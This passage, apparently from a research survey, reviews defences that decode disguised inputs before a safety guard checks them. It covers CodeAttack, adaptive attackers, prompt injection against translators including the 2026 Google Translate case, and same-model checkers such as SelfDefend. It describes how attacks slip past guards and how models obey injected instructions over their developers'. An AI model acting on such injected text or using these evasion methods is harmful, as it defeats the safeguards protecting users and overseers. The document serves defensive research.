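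The restatement describes the code accurately, but it isn't faithful, because it leaves out the request that the target model will act on. Only 4% of Qwen's CodeAttack restatements conveyed the original request. Without a defense, Qwen gave harmful answers to 59% of CodeAttack inputs, so it can carry out a request that it doesn't report when asked to decode the input.

Decoding cut Llama Guard 3's block rate on CodeAttack inputs from 94% in their raw form to 21% as restatements, and the attack's success rate against it rose from 2% to 49%. Part of the protection lost was a response to the code format itself, since wrapping harmless requests in the same code raised the guard's block rate on them from 10% to 61%.

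Zhang and colleagues first gave the same explanation for WildGuard, that decoding destroyed a signal the guard was using, but later withdrew it. An early measurement fit this explanation, since WildGuard's block rate on CodeAttack fell from 38% to 28% after decoding. When they corrected their version of the attack, the rate stayed flat. WildGuard mostly misses the attack in either form.

The distraction grid also gets past decoding, but reguarding largely fixes this. The restatement condenses the scattered parts into something vague, while the transcription contains them all. WildGuard blocked 29% of these attacks when it labelled only the restatement and 84% when it also labelled the transcription. Reguarding helps less with CodeAttack, where WildGuard still blocked only 45%, because it handles the undecoded text poorly too.

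### Attempts to do better

Zhang and colleagues tried several changes, most of which reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Adjusting the guards' thresholds didn't help, because four of the five guards could keep over-refusal at or below 35% only by blocking nothing. Rewording the two decoding instructions had a surprisingly large effect. One paraphrase cut WildGuard's ensemble attack success rate on nine of the attacks from 45% to 28%, but raised over-refusal from 63.5% to 78.5%.

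They also replaced the decoder with Llama-3.3-70B, a separate model ten times as large, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen still transcribed images and answered requests. In a preliminary check, the larger model restated all 40 harmful prompts, so decoder refusals were not a problem here. With GuardReasoner-VL and reguarding, the success rate of image attacks fell from 25% to 5%, almost entirely because the larger model's restatements kept the point of the distraction grid. But the success rate of text attacks rose from 14% to 25%, and the net change was not significant. The comparison also leaves out CodeAttack, so it is still unknown whether a stronger decoder would report the hidden words.

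The most promising change was adding SemanticSmooth, a different kind of defence. It has another model paraphrase the input five times, gets the target model's answer to each paraphrase and uses a majority vote to choose one answer. As in Bin Safi's experiment, the target answers only rewritten text. By itself, SemanticSmooth cut CodeAttack's success rate from 59% to 2%, because a summary of a program can't be run or completed. Placed behind WildGuard with decoding and reguarding, it lowered the ensemble attack success rate to 30%, the lowest in the study, with over-refusal unchanged at 84%. That result comes from one guard and one target model, and the evidence for the improvement is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04, uncorrected).

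### Attacks on the pipeline itself

None of the attacks in the study tried prompt injection on the decoder, but some targeted other parts of the design.

One attack exploits the length limit on restatements. An attacking model rewrites the request so that an accurate two-sentence summary sounds legitimate, but a full answer would still contain the harmful details. This worked 61% of the time against undefended Qwen. WildGuard alone cut that to 14%, and adding decoding cut it to 9%.

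Two more attacks split the request between the text and the image. Splitting achieved little because the pipeline joins the two parts before the guard reads them. With decoding, the attacks succeeded against WildGuard 5% and 1% of the time. A published attack that makes the model reassemble a request from fragments also failed, though the guards stopped most of its attempts before decoding could make a difference.

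In the most serious attempt, an attacking model, GPT-4.1-mini, had information about how the pipeline worked, received feedback on whether each attempt was blocked or refused, and rewrote the request up to eight times. Its success rate against WildGuard with decoding was 38% in one run and 31% in another, up from 7% for the same idea without feedback. With reguarding, it was 25%. Letting the attacker choose between text and several kinds of image made no clear difference.

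In the 38% run, the pipeline answered 94 of the 100 final requests, but most of the answers were harmless. To get an innocent restatement, the attacker often removed the harmful part of the request. One request for propaganda about the Korean War became a request for a balanced article on the war's origins. Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker has trouble getting both a harmful answer and an innocent restatement, since whatever makes the answer harmful also makes the restatement look harmful.

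This constraint on the attacker holds only if the decoder restates requests faithfully. The attacking model was told to find requests that sound harmless even when faithfully restated. An injection that made the decoder write an innocent sentence instead would leave the harmful request intact for the answering stage, so the attacker would not have to make it less harmful. Reguarding might still catch the request, since the guard would also label the undecoded text, but not if that text is in a cipher only the target can read.

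Even without injection, 38% is a low estimate of what an adaptive attacker could achieve. Someone who tried all eleven fixed encodings against the same pipeline would succeed on 68% of the requests. The study also used a modest attacking model and a budget of nine queries, far less effort than Nasr and colleagues put into breaking published defences. The adaptive results show that some obvious tricks fail, but they don't establish an upper limit on the attack success rate.

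### Other tests of decoding first

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) got a much better trade-off from a similar design. Their system asks GPT-4o to rewrite an input as a plain English instruction and then gives GPT-4o the rewritten version. If the model refuses, the system blocks the input. Otherwise, GPT-4o answers the original input. The system has no separate guard, so screening depends entirely on the target model's own tendency to refuse.

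The experiments tested recover-and-reguard on the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, which both spread a request over several pictures. It cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6%, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia system run for comparison, cut the attack success rate to 7% but refused 42% of the harmless requests.

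Several differences could explain why this went so much better than the experiments with Qwen. GPT-4o is a far more capable decoder, and Broomfield and colleagues recommend that the rewriting model be at least as capable as the target. Their harmless requests were everyday tasks rather than prompts chosen to look dangerous, though they sensibly encoded them in the same way as the harmful ones. The system also faced two attacks rather than an attacker who could choose the best of eleven. Broomfield and colleagues reported no attacks on the rewriting step.

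Other designs use ordinary software for decoding, as *DecipherGuard* does for a few known text formats. *TYPO* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, tested a defence that extracts text from generated images with a character-recognition program and passes it to Llama Guard. Mirrored and vertical text worked particularly well against this defence because the generators could draw it easily but the program had trouble reading it.

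Some reported successes for defences of this kind may come from a testing mistake. A benchmark record often stores the plain request next to the encoded one, and the test software can accidentally give the defence the plain version. In Zhang and colleagues' companion paper, WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 encoded attacks when given the plain requests, and 28 to 30 when given the text the attacker sent. A test with this mistake in effect sets *d* to 1, crediting the defence with perfect decoding it didn't do.

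ECSO, an earlier defence that turns images into captions, shows the same problem. It appeared to lower one attack's success rate by 63 points when its internal checks had the plain request. When they had only the attacker's text, the reduction was 3 points and not significant. The companion paper's audit of other researchers' code found that giving a defence the plain request is an easy mistake to make, but found no published result inflated by it. *Blind, Not Weak* originally made the same mistake in its tests of ECSO and SemanticSmooth, and correcting it changed their ensemble attack success rates by at most seven points.

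## Translators that obey the text they are given

An attacker can write text that gives instructions to the decoder, but the recover-and-reguard experiments did not test this kind of attack. The best-measured substitute for such a test is translation, since a translator, like a decoder, has to restate a text without acting on it. For example, "Répondez en un mot : quelle est la capitale de l'Italie ?" should be translated as "Answer in one word: what is the capital of Italy?" A system that outputs "Rome" has followed the text instead of translating it. In 2024 researchers measured how often language models make this mistake, and in February 2026 users found Google Translate making it.

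### Larger models were sometimes easier to divert

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) built a test from 817 factual questions in English. They made German, French, Romanian and Russian versions with mBART-50, a network trained only to translate, because it has no tendency to answer questions. In the attack version, a sentence before each question tells the system to answer the question instead of translating it.

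They tested six families of models, ranging from 61 million to 175 billion parameters: T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-3, InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 2-chat. FLAN-T5, InstructGPT and Llama 2-chat had extra training in following instructions.

BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference translation, so it can score an answer to a question above a translation of it. In one example from Sun and Miceli-Barone, a good translation scored 23, while an answer that reused most of the question's words scored 39. They therefore counted the outputs that ended in a question mark. This measure is crude, since a model can pass by copying the question without translating it, as some Llama 2 models did.

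Larger models generally did better without the attack, but the attack often changed this pattern. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated from English into German or French under attack, their scores peaked at the middle sizes and dropped sharply at the largest. Llama 2's scores fell as the model got larger when it translated into English without an example to copy. Llama 2-chat did worst at its middle size, and the T5 families showed no clear trend.

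The decline plausibly occurs because larger models get better at following the attacker's instruction as well as the developer's. But it reversed in two later OpenAI models as large as the biggest GPT-3. Sun and Miceli-Barone tentatively attribute the reversal to training on code or on instructions. Adding one example translation to the prompt also removed the decline in Llama 2.

These models are long out of date, and the study used only one attack sentence. It still gives a reason not to assume that the target model, usually the most capable in the system, is also the decoder that best resists instructions in the text it decodes.

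### The 2024 translation competition

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, extended the test to the systems and language pairs in that year's competition at WMT, the main machine translation conference. The suite has six subtasks:

- **Clean:** the questions alone, with no attack.
- **Direct instruction:** much the same attack as in the earlier study.
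- **Task switch:** the text imitates a finished translation, then asks the system to answer a question, as if the translating were over.
- **Task switch with example:** the same, plus a sample question and its answer.
- **Two JSON versions:** both task switches again, written in a format that programs use to exchange data, in case the system wraps its users' text in that format.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the percentage of outputs classified as answers, averaged over language pairs.

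| Subtask | General-purpose models | Language models specialised in translation | Online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Direct instruction | 46 | 26 | 14 |
| Task switch | 39 | 31 | 32 |
| Task switch with example | 36 | 27 | 28 |
| Task switch, JSON | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Task switch with example, JSON | 22 | 10 | 6 |

The general-purpose group includes GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. The online services are four commercial products that the organisers kept anonymous. Another group of systems with other designs averaged 22% under the direct instruction, but some of them could barely translate.

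The general-purpose models answered 46% of the time even though the organisers had put four example translations in each prompt. A single example helped Llama 2 in the earlier study, but adding examples evidently does not solve the problem for all models.

Averages also hide large differences between models and languages. Claude 3 had the highest BLEU score of the 21 systems on clean questions from English to Russian, but under the direct instruction it answered nearly every question, almost always in English. GPT-4 answered 78.5% of the questions when translating into Russian but only 20% when translating into German. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 87% and 14%. A company that tests its decoder in one language therefore learns little about how it will behave in another, and the same is probably true of ciphers.

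### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o mini made mistakes as a judge, as Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge, and no human checked its labels. Most of the "answers" it found on clean questions, about 6%, are probably labeling errors.

The judge seems to have labelled far too many task-switching outputs as answers. With the added example, one online service's English-to-Russian output matched the reference translation better than it had on clean questions, with a BLEU score of 83 compared with 58. The judge labelled 78% of these outputs as answers, although every one was closer to the correct translation than to any listed answer. A faithful translation of this attack contains a sample question followed by its answer, which probably caused the mislabelling. The table is therefore poor evidence that task switching works on online services.

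The figures for the direct instruction are more reliable. Another measure in the suite compares the characters in each output with the correct translation and with the listed answers. Outputs were closer to the translation than to the answers 63% of the time for general-purpose models, 74% for specialised models and 98% for online services. This measure ranks the groups in the same order, although the online services' true answer rate may be well below 14%.

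Many outputs from the JSON attacks were neither translations nor answers. The suite counts these as failures to translate, but they would be less dangerous to a guard than a fluent sentence would be.

The suite also has a combined score for successful attacks, but this is not a success rate, because it averages 0.27 even on clean questions, close to the 0.29 under the direct instruction. Systems that translated better tended to have lower combined scores, but translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation. All the attacks were fixed, single-line texts, so the suite doesn't measure what an adaptive attacker could do.

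### Newer models

Some newer results come from garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. In its translation tests, the text contains an instruction to output a set phrase instead of translating, and garak searches the output for that phrase. This is closer to what an attacker would need to get past a guard, because the attacker chooses what the model outputs.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) publishes results from these tests. Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed only 55 of 256 attempts when translating into French and 84 of 256 into Chinese. Google's much smaller gemma-3n-E4B-it passed 13 of 256 into French. Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B passed 130 attempts when translating into Chinese, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 253.

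These scores are rough and could be too high or too low. The set phrases are already in French or Chinese, so a faithful translation might well leave them in place, which the program would count as a failure. The phrases are also rude, so a model that refused to repeat them, or returned nothing, would pass without producing a good translation. The gap between 13 and 253 is too large to ignore, but part of it may reflect how willing each model is to print a rude phrase.

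These are all open models, and most are small. The results suggest that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2024, but they don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would follow such instructions.

### Google Translate in February 2026

Google switched its translation service to Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. A few weeks later, the Tumblr user Argumate posted screenshots of the service answering questions. Argumate had entered a question in Chinese, followed by a line of English asking for an answer within the translation. Google Translate should have returned the question in English and left the second line unchanged. Instead, it gave the question in English followed by an answer.

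*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt on 7 February to repeat this. The author used a desktop browser and a connection routed through Chicago. All but one of Argumate's examples worked. When asked whether it thought it was conscious, the system answered about half the time and otherwise translated the question. Questions in Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French worked as well as those in Chinese. The service also added two and two and named the capital of France.

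The attack failed when the author translated out of English, wrote the instruction in another language, or reworded it. The author had no good explanation for why rewording mattered, but suggested that the original phrase might resemble Google's own instructions to the model. A commenter succeeded with a variant that asked for a longer rewrite of the text, so the original wording was not strictly necessary.

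Other people could not reproduce the attack. Some commenters got plain translations on Android phones or desktop computers, and one found that the same desktop browser stopped answering the question when it identified itself to Google as a phone. Google was probably serving different systems to different users. Haines reports in *Google Translate PWNED* that she wasn't offered the new "Advanced" mode, which had launched only in the United States and India, and that her copy of Google Translate just translated the text. The one-in-two success rate comes from one tester asking one question on one day, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack worked across Google's users.

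The Decoder reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, had used the technique behind the odd answers about consciousness to get instructions for making drugs and malware.

Google had made no public comment by 9 February, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), which advised users to switch back to "Classic" mode. The LessWrong author considered reporting the flaw but decided against it because Google excludes prompt injection from its rewards for reporting AI bugs. On 26 February Google announced new features. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) says they move the product toward a "more assistant-like experience", which may well make it harder to keep translating separate from answering.

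Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, acknowledged in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that such attacks are not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish was discussing Google's office software, not Translate.

### Reading an instruction without following it

To translate "answer in one word" correctly, a model has to work out that the phrase is an instruction, what it requires and which question it applies to. It needs the same information to carry out the instruction. *Prompt injection in Google Translate* makes this argument. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by keeping the model from understanding commands, because the model would then translate them badly.

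A language model chooses between translating a question and answering it through its probabilities for the next word. In the example about Italy, "Answer" begins a translation and "Rome" begins a reply. The developer's instruction to translate makes "Answer" more likely, and an attacker adds text that makes "Rome" more likely. Both instructions reach the model as one stream of text, which is the weakness David C described. If neither word has a probability near zero, the same input can produce a translation on one attempt and an answer on the next. This may explain the inconsistent results with Google Translate, although differences between servers could too.

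Understanding an instruction allows a model to follow it but does not force it to, as the argument is sometimes overstated to claim. Whether the model follows the instruction depends largely on what else it has learned to do. In the LessWrong test, Google Translate correctly translated most of the reworded instructions instead of following them, even though it presumably understood them just as well. Older translation systems also routinely process commands without carrying them out.

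### Specialised training as a partial remedy

Training a model on translation until it does little else should make it less likely to obey the text it is given, and the competition results support this. Under the direct instruction, specialised language models answered the question instead of translating it 26% of the time, compared with 46% for general-purpose models. They also translated clean questions slightly better on average. Miceli-Barone and Sun suggest that the fine-tuning steers these models away from other tasks.

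However, the gain varies widely between models. From English to Russian, the specialised systems IOL_Research and Unbabel-Tower70B answered 54% and 33% of the questions, while two general-purpose models, Aya23 and NVIDIA-NeMo, answered 11% and 15%. Specialised training seems to lower the risk on average, but it guarantees little about any particular model.

Google Translate shows that giving a model a single job, in a product with no chat window, isn't enough to stop it from obeying the text it is given. The case can't settle how well specialised training works, because neither the exact model nor its training is public. The title of the LessWrong post attributes the behaviour to task-specific fine-tuning, but the post itself says that Google may have done something else. Haines supposes that Google only gave the model brief instructions to translate.

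The two modes of Google Translate offer a better comparison. According to Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot*, Google added the Gemini-based model to handle idioms, nuance and conversational language, and this understanding also made it prone to answering questions instead of translating them. The older Classic mode translated less fluently but did not answer questions. This fits the low answer rates of the online services in 2024, some of which may have used networks trained only to translate.

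Such a network couldn't serve as a guard's decoder because it couldn't decode an improvised cipher or a riddle. Self-decoding adds another difficulty because the target model must still follow users' instructions when it answers them. A company could train a separate copy only to decode, but the more the training changes that copy, the less certain it is that the copy and the target model will interpret an input the same way.

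### From a hijacked translator to a failed guard

None of these cases involved a guard, so their relevance to guards is an inference. To get past a self-decoding system, an injected instruction would have to make the decoder write a harmless sentence for the guard, and the target model would still have to answer the original request.

The translation studies provide mostly indirect evidence that instructions can divert a decoder. They measure how often a model answers a question it should have translated. If a decoder answered a harmful question, the guard would receive a harmful answer and could block it. In Argumate's examples, the output also included the translated question, so a guard would have received the request as well. An attacker needs the decoder to replace the request with something harmless, and only garak's tests measure anything similar.

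The target model might not answer the request either. It receives the attacker's whole message, including the instruction meant for the decoder. If it follows that instruction again, the attacker gets an innocent sentence and no harmful answer. The attack works only if the instruction affects the decoding call and not the answering call. An instruction that mentions the translation, as the one in the Google case did, might do this, because the answering call involves no translation. Even then, the target model could refuse the request.

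Even occasional hijacks could let many harmful requests past the guard. In the earlier example, the decoder restated 95% of harmful requests faithfully and the guard caught about 93% of them. Suppose an attacker's instruction diverts that decoder 26% of the time, the rate at which specialised models answered questions in 2024, and always makes it produce an innocent sentence. The share of faithful restatements then falls to about 70%, and so does the guard's catch rate. If attempts are independent, an attacker with five tries would get at least one past the guard about 83% of the time. A diversion rate of 46% would lower the catch rate to about 53%. The real rate of innocent replacements could be higher or lower than either diversion rate, since the competition measured a different kind of failure.

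Translation also differs from the restatement that Zhang and colleagues asked for. A translator has to keep a command as a command, whereas their decoder describes what the user wants. Rewording a command as "The user asks for the capital of Italy in one word" might make it easier for the model to resist. But a summary can leave things out, so when a decoder drops the harmful part of a message, the omission may look like ordinary brevity.

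One possible defence is to search the original message for instructions before decoding it. This would have been easy in the Google case, because the instruction was in plain English and versions in French, German and Japanese failed. There is some other evidence that English instructions are more effective. In Sun and Miceli-Barone's attacks, 49% of English-to-German outputs ended in a question mark, compared with 63% of German-to-English outputs. But part of that gap was already there on clean questions, and the two averages don't cover the same models.

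*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar check on an undefended Gemini 2.0. Google's researchers took English attack texts meant to extract a passport number and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation made 74% of them less successful, especially those that had worked best. But an automated search had found these texts by trying them in English, so some drop in success after translation is to be expected. Texts that had been weak in English sometimes became stronger, most of all in Chinese.

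The competition results suggest that a filter that looks for English commands would miss some effective attacks. In the two language pairs that didn't start from English, general-purpose models gave answers 23 percentage points less often when the direct instruction was in English than when it was in Czech or Japanese, while online services gave answers 17 points more often when it was in English. An attacker could also try putting the command in the same cipher as the request.

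Another defence is to check the decoder's output. Haines suggests verifying that a response looks like a translation before the user receives it. Software can easily catch an output that is in the wrong language or far shorter than the input, and this would have stopped many of Claude 3's English answers in the competition. These checks would not catch an innocent sentence of the right length and language that the decoder gave in place of the real message. Miceli-Barone and Sun could detect answers that looked like translations because they had a reference translation for every question, but a guard that already had the decoded text of a message would not need the decoder.

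## One model as both assistant and checker

A translator only has to restate a text, but in three defences published in 2024, the model that answers users must also work out the intent behind a message or judge whether the message is safe to answer. None of these defences needs a separate guard, so they give direct evidence on whether a model makes the same mistake as assistant and as checker.

Using the same model as a checker might help because models often answer requests that they can recognise as harmful. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), most of the open models tested on 500 disguised harmful requests were better at labelling the requests as harmful than at refusing them. Many jailbreaks tell the model how to answer, for example as a character who has no rules, and those instructions are less relevant when the model only has to label the message.

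### Three designs

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, put both roles in one conversation:

1. The system asks the model to state the essential intention of the user's message, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, and not to answer it yet.
2. The model writes its statement.
3. The system tells the model to answer the original message and to keep to its own safety rules.

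Nothing in this design can block a message, so it works only if the model refuses in the last step.

SelfDefend, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SELFDEFEND*, introduced, runs the two roles side by side:

1. The system sends the message to two instances of a model at the same time.
2. The first instance starts to answer, but the system holds the answer back.
3. The second instance looks for anything that breaks its safety rules. In the "direct" version, it quotes the offending part of the message. In the "intent" version, it first summarises the true intent in a sentence and then quotes the offending part of that summary. If it finds nothing, it replies "No".
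4. After a "No", the system releases the answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that names the offending part.

The intent version is close to self-decoding, except that the same call writes the plain-text statement and judges it.

The third design is self-evaluation. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested several forms of it in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*. A generator model answers users, and an evaluator, which can be the same model or a different one, labels content as harmful or harmless. The evaluator reads the input, the reply, or both. Reading only the input takes the least compute, because the system can block a message before the generator writes anything.

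### Results and costs in 2024

The table gives average attack success rates from the original papers. The papers used different attacks, so the rows show how much each defence changed the rate from its own baseline, not which defence is best.

| Defence | Protected models | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention Analysis | Five open models with weak safety training | 72.7% | 3.8% |
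| Intention Analysis | Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 23.6% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | GPT-4 | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Self-evaluation, input only | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 0% |

The tests of Intention Analysis in the table used role-play prompts, story scenarios and automatically generated attacks. The SelfDefend tests also included 315 prompts in Bengali and requests split into innocent-looking pieces. Brown and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, which adds a string of characters found by automated search to an English request. Most of the scoring was crude, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack even if it contained nothing harmful.

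Intention Analysis is slow because the model has to write its statement before it answers. Time per request rose from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds for Vicuna-7B and from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds for GPT-3.5. It also made some models less useful. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to ordinary instructions with reference answers, Llama 3's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%. These are large losses for two of the best models tested, although Zhang, Ding and colleagues say the defence does not significantly compromise helpfulness.

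SelfDefend adds almost no delay, since the second instance usually has to write only "No" while the first is still answering. In three of four configurations, more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay, although every message still needs a second call to a model. The share of ordinary prompts that got an answer fell from 97.3% to 94.6% with the direct version on GPT-4. In their survey of guards, Wang and colleagues found that the direct version blocked 22.1% of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts from OR-Bench, the highest rate of any guard they compared.

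In Brown and colleagues' tests of self-evaluation, the models prompted to act as evaluators rejected at most 2% of 100 harmless requests. But when a meaningless string was added to the end of each request, Vicuna rejected 91% of them and Llama 2 rejected 11%, while Llama 3 and GPT-4 rejected none. When the added string came from a real attack, GPT-4 rejected 68% and the other three rejected all of them. The evaluators were therefore reacting partly to the strings, so an attack success rate near zero is weak evidence that they understood the requests.

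These models are now old. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) compares defences on newer models by security, usefulness and cost. Self-evaluation ranked first in one comparison, but in another, on Qwen3.5-4B, the undefended model ranked second for security and usefulness combined, behind only the same model given a short reminder to be safe.

### Whether the stated intention has to be right

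Intention Analysis seems to depend only partly on the model understanding the request. Zhang, Ding and colleagues replaced the model's statements of intent with a placeholder or random text. The defence got worse as they replaced more statements, but even when every statement was wrong, fewer than 10% of the role-play attacks succeeded, far below the undefended rate. They credit the two-step format of the conversation. The safety instruction just before the answer may also help, but a reminder can't explain the whole effect, because 41% of the same attacks succeeded against Vicuna-7B with a safety reminder alone, compared with 3% with Intention Analysis.

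So we can't conclude much from the results about whether a separate guard could rely on such statements. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that several models recognised the intention nearly every time, but they counted a statement as correct if it began with the phrase the instructions called for, because they had found that statements beginning this way were generally right. Recognition also didn't guarantee a refusal. MPT-30B recognised nearly all the intentions by this measure, yet 19% of one set of attacks succeeded against it.

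The defence also made GPT-3.5 safer against requests written in several ciphers, and it remained effective in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Javanese. Zhang, Ding and colleagues left smaller models out of these tests because such models often gave invalid answers to the foreign-language prompts and may not be able to use ciphers. The tests scored the final answers, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 stated the hidden requests correctly.

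In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) retested Intention Analysis on newer models and against more persistent attacks. They also trained models to infer the intention behind a request before answering, a method they call Intent-FT. The table gives success rates for two attacks that revise a prompt repeatedly. In PAIR, another model rewrites the request based on the target's replies, while the adaptive search tries up to 200 variations. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model gave the answer the maximum score for harm.

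| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive search | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive search | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive search | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Intention Analysis barely protected Qwen, though on all three models it stopped every attack that used a fixed story scenario. The 2024 results therefore hold for that kind of attack, but not for attackers who keep trying. Yeo and colleagues found that the intentions the model stated often missed the hidden harm, and that the model then answered in the tone the attack had set.

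For the open models, the training set had only 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the intention statement for each harmful example from the plain version of the request, so the examples taught the models to recover what the disguise concealed. A safe reply followed each statement. The statements did not label requests as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could cause a false refusal. This seems to have worked. On 250 harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often after training, whereas Intention Analysis made them refuse more.

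Yeo and colleagues also took PAIR attacks that had already succeeded against untrained models and gave them to those models again, this time with the trained models' statements. The attacks' success rates fell substantially for Llama and almost to zero for GPT-4.1-mini, but much less for Qwen. This is better evidence for decoding than the original Intention Analysis results, because the statements themselves changed what an otherwise unprotected model did. But Yeo and colleagues left out a published cipher attack because it succeeded less than half the time even without a defence. Nobody has shown that this training makes a model decode ciphers more faithfully.

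Stating the intention first doesn't help every model. In the SelfDefend tests, GPT-3.5 was a much better checker when it summarised the intent first, but GPT-4 was better when it looked for the harmful part directly. Averaged over ten attacks, the attack success rate against GPT-4 was 5.0% with the direct version and 9.4% with the intent version. A summary can lose details that a capable checker would have noticed in the original, as happened in the recover-and-reguard experiments.

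### How often both roles failed together

The SelfDefend results include the failure rates of the protected model alone, the checker alone, and the two combined. If the model and checker failed independently, the combined rate would be the product of their separate rates. The table compares this product with the reported combined rate for the intent version. TAP is an attack similar to PAIR that explores several rewrites at once.

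| Model and attack | Model alone fails | Checker alone fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Bengali | 39% | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 8% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 72% | 37% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-4, PAIR | 33% | 21% | 7% | 18% |
| GPT-4, TAP | 31% | 20% | 6% | 17% |

On Bengali, the checker missed more harmful requests than the protected model answered harmfully, yet adding it still cut the attack success rate by about half for GPT-3.5 and by three quarters for GPT-4. The two roles failed on largely different prompts. Some of this protection may have come from the models' poor Bengali. Any answer that wasn't harmful counted as a success for the defence, even a muddled one, and better models would give fewer muddled answers.

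On PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 mostly failed as assistant and as checker on the same prompts. The protected model answered about six in seven of the PAIR prompts that the checker missed. The checker still helped, but much less than its own failure rate would suggest. The true overlap may be smaller, because an attacking model sometimes rewrites a request until it is harmless, as in the recover-and-reguard tests. The scoring would still count that as a successful attack.

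A weak checker can add almost nothing even without much overlap. With the direct version, GPT-3.5 as a checker did no better than its own refusals on any of the ten attacks. It missed 98% of common role-play prompts, while its own refusals failed on only 26%. The combined system lowered the average attack success rate only from 65.5% to 59.8%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested prompt injection. They trained a small Llama 2 model on GPT-4's judgments to make the checkers, then ran an automated search for text that would make a checker reply "No" when added to a harmful request. This worked for 21% of requests with the direct version and 17% with the intent version. The researchers consider these rates low, but about one harmful request in six still got past the intent version, which had to summarise the request before judging it. The test did not measure whether the protected model would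 then have answered.

McCauley and Schulz (2025), writing for the security vendor HiddenLayer, reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that a single input could get past both the protected model and the model judging it in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to this finding.

### Inputs optimised against both roles

Brown and colleagues tested shared failure more directly by optimising inputs against the generator and the evaluator together. The table gives the results when the same model filled both roles. With no evaluator and inputs optimised only against the generator, the success rate was 95% for Vicuna and 45% for Llama 2.

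| Model | What the evaluator read | Attack beat the generator | Attack beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Input only | 81% | 57% |
| Vicuna | Input and reply | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | Input only | 27% | 27% |
| Llama 2 | Input and reply | 28% | 15% |

The attack worked better when the evaluator read only the input. In that version, both roles receive the same text, and the attacker controls all of it. When the evaluator also reads the reply, the attacker has to get a harmful answer and make the evaluator overlook it, but can't write that answer directly.

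This advantage was less consistent across other searches for such inputs. The best result against Vicuna was 59% when the evaluator read only the input and 49% when it also read the reply. Against Llama 2, one search reached 37% with the reply included, higher than any result reported for the input-only version. Reading only the reply was not safe either. In a related attack that used the reply to influence the evaluator, the success rate against Vicuna was 67% when the evaluator read only the reply and 21% when it also read the input.

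The defended models still did better than undefended ones, for two reasons. An input that has to defeat both roles is usually worse at defeating the generator. Against Vicuna's generator, for example, attack success fell from 95% to 81% or 43%. The evaluator then caught some of the remaining attacks. When Llama 2's evaluator read only the input, it missed every attack, so the whole drop in attack success from 45% to 27% came from the difficulty of finding an input that worked on both roles.

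Brown and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation does not make a model easier to attack. This is almost true by design, since an evaluator that can only block replies can't turn a failed attack into a successful one. The amount of protection it adds is less certain, because a better search for attacks could find some that still succeed. They acknowledge that their attacks are not the strongest possible. They also tested only English, so they did not measure what happens when the evaluator has to decode the input or the reply.

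The attack succeeded 10% of the time when GPT-4 evaluated Vicuna's inputs and replies, about half as often as when Vicuna evaluated itself. This doesn't compare the two evaluators fairly, since the inputs appear to be the ones optimised against Vicuna. But a defender could realistically have this advantage if the attacker can't optimise against the evaluator in use.

### A fresh conversation or a different model

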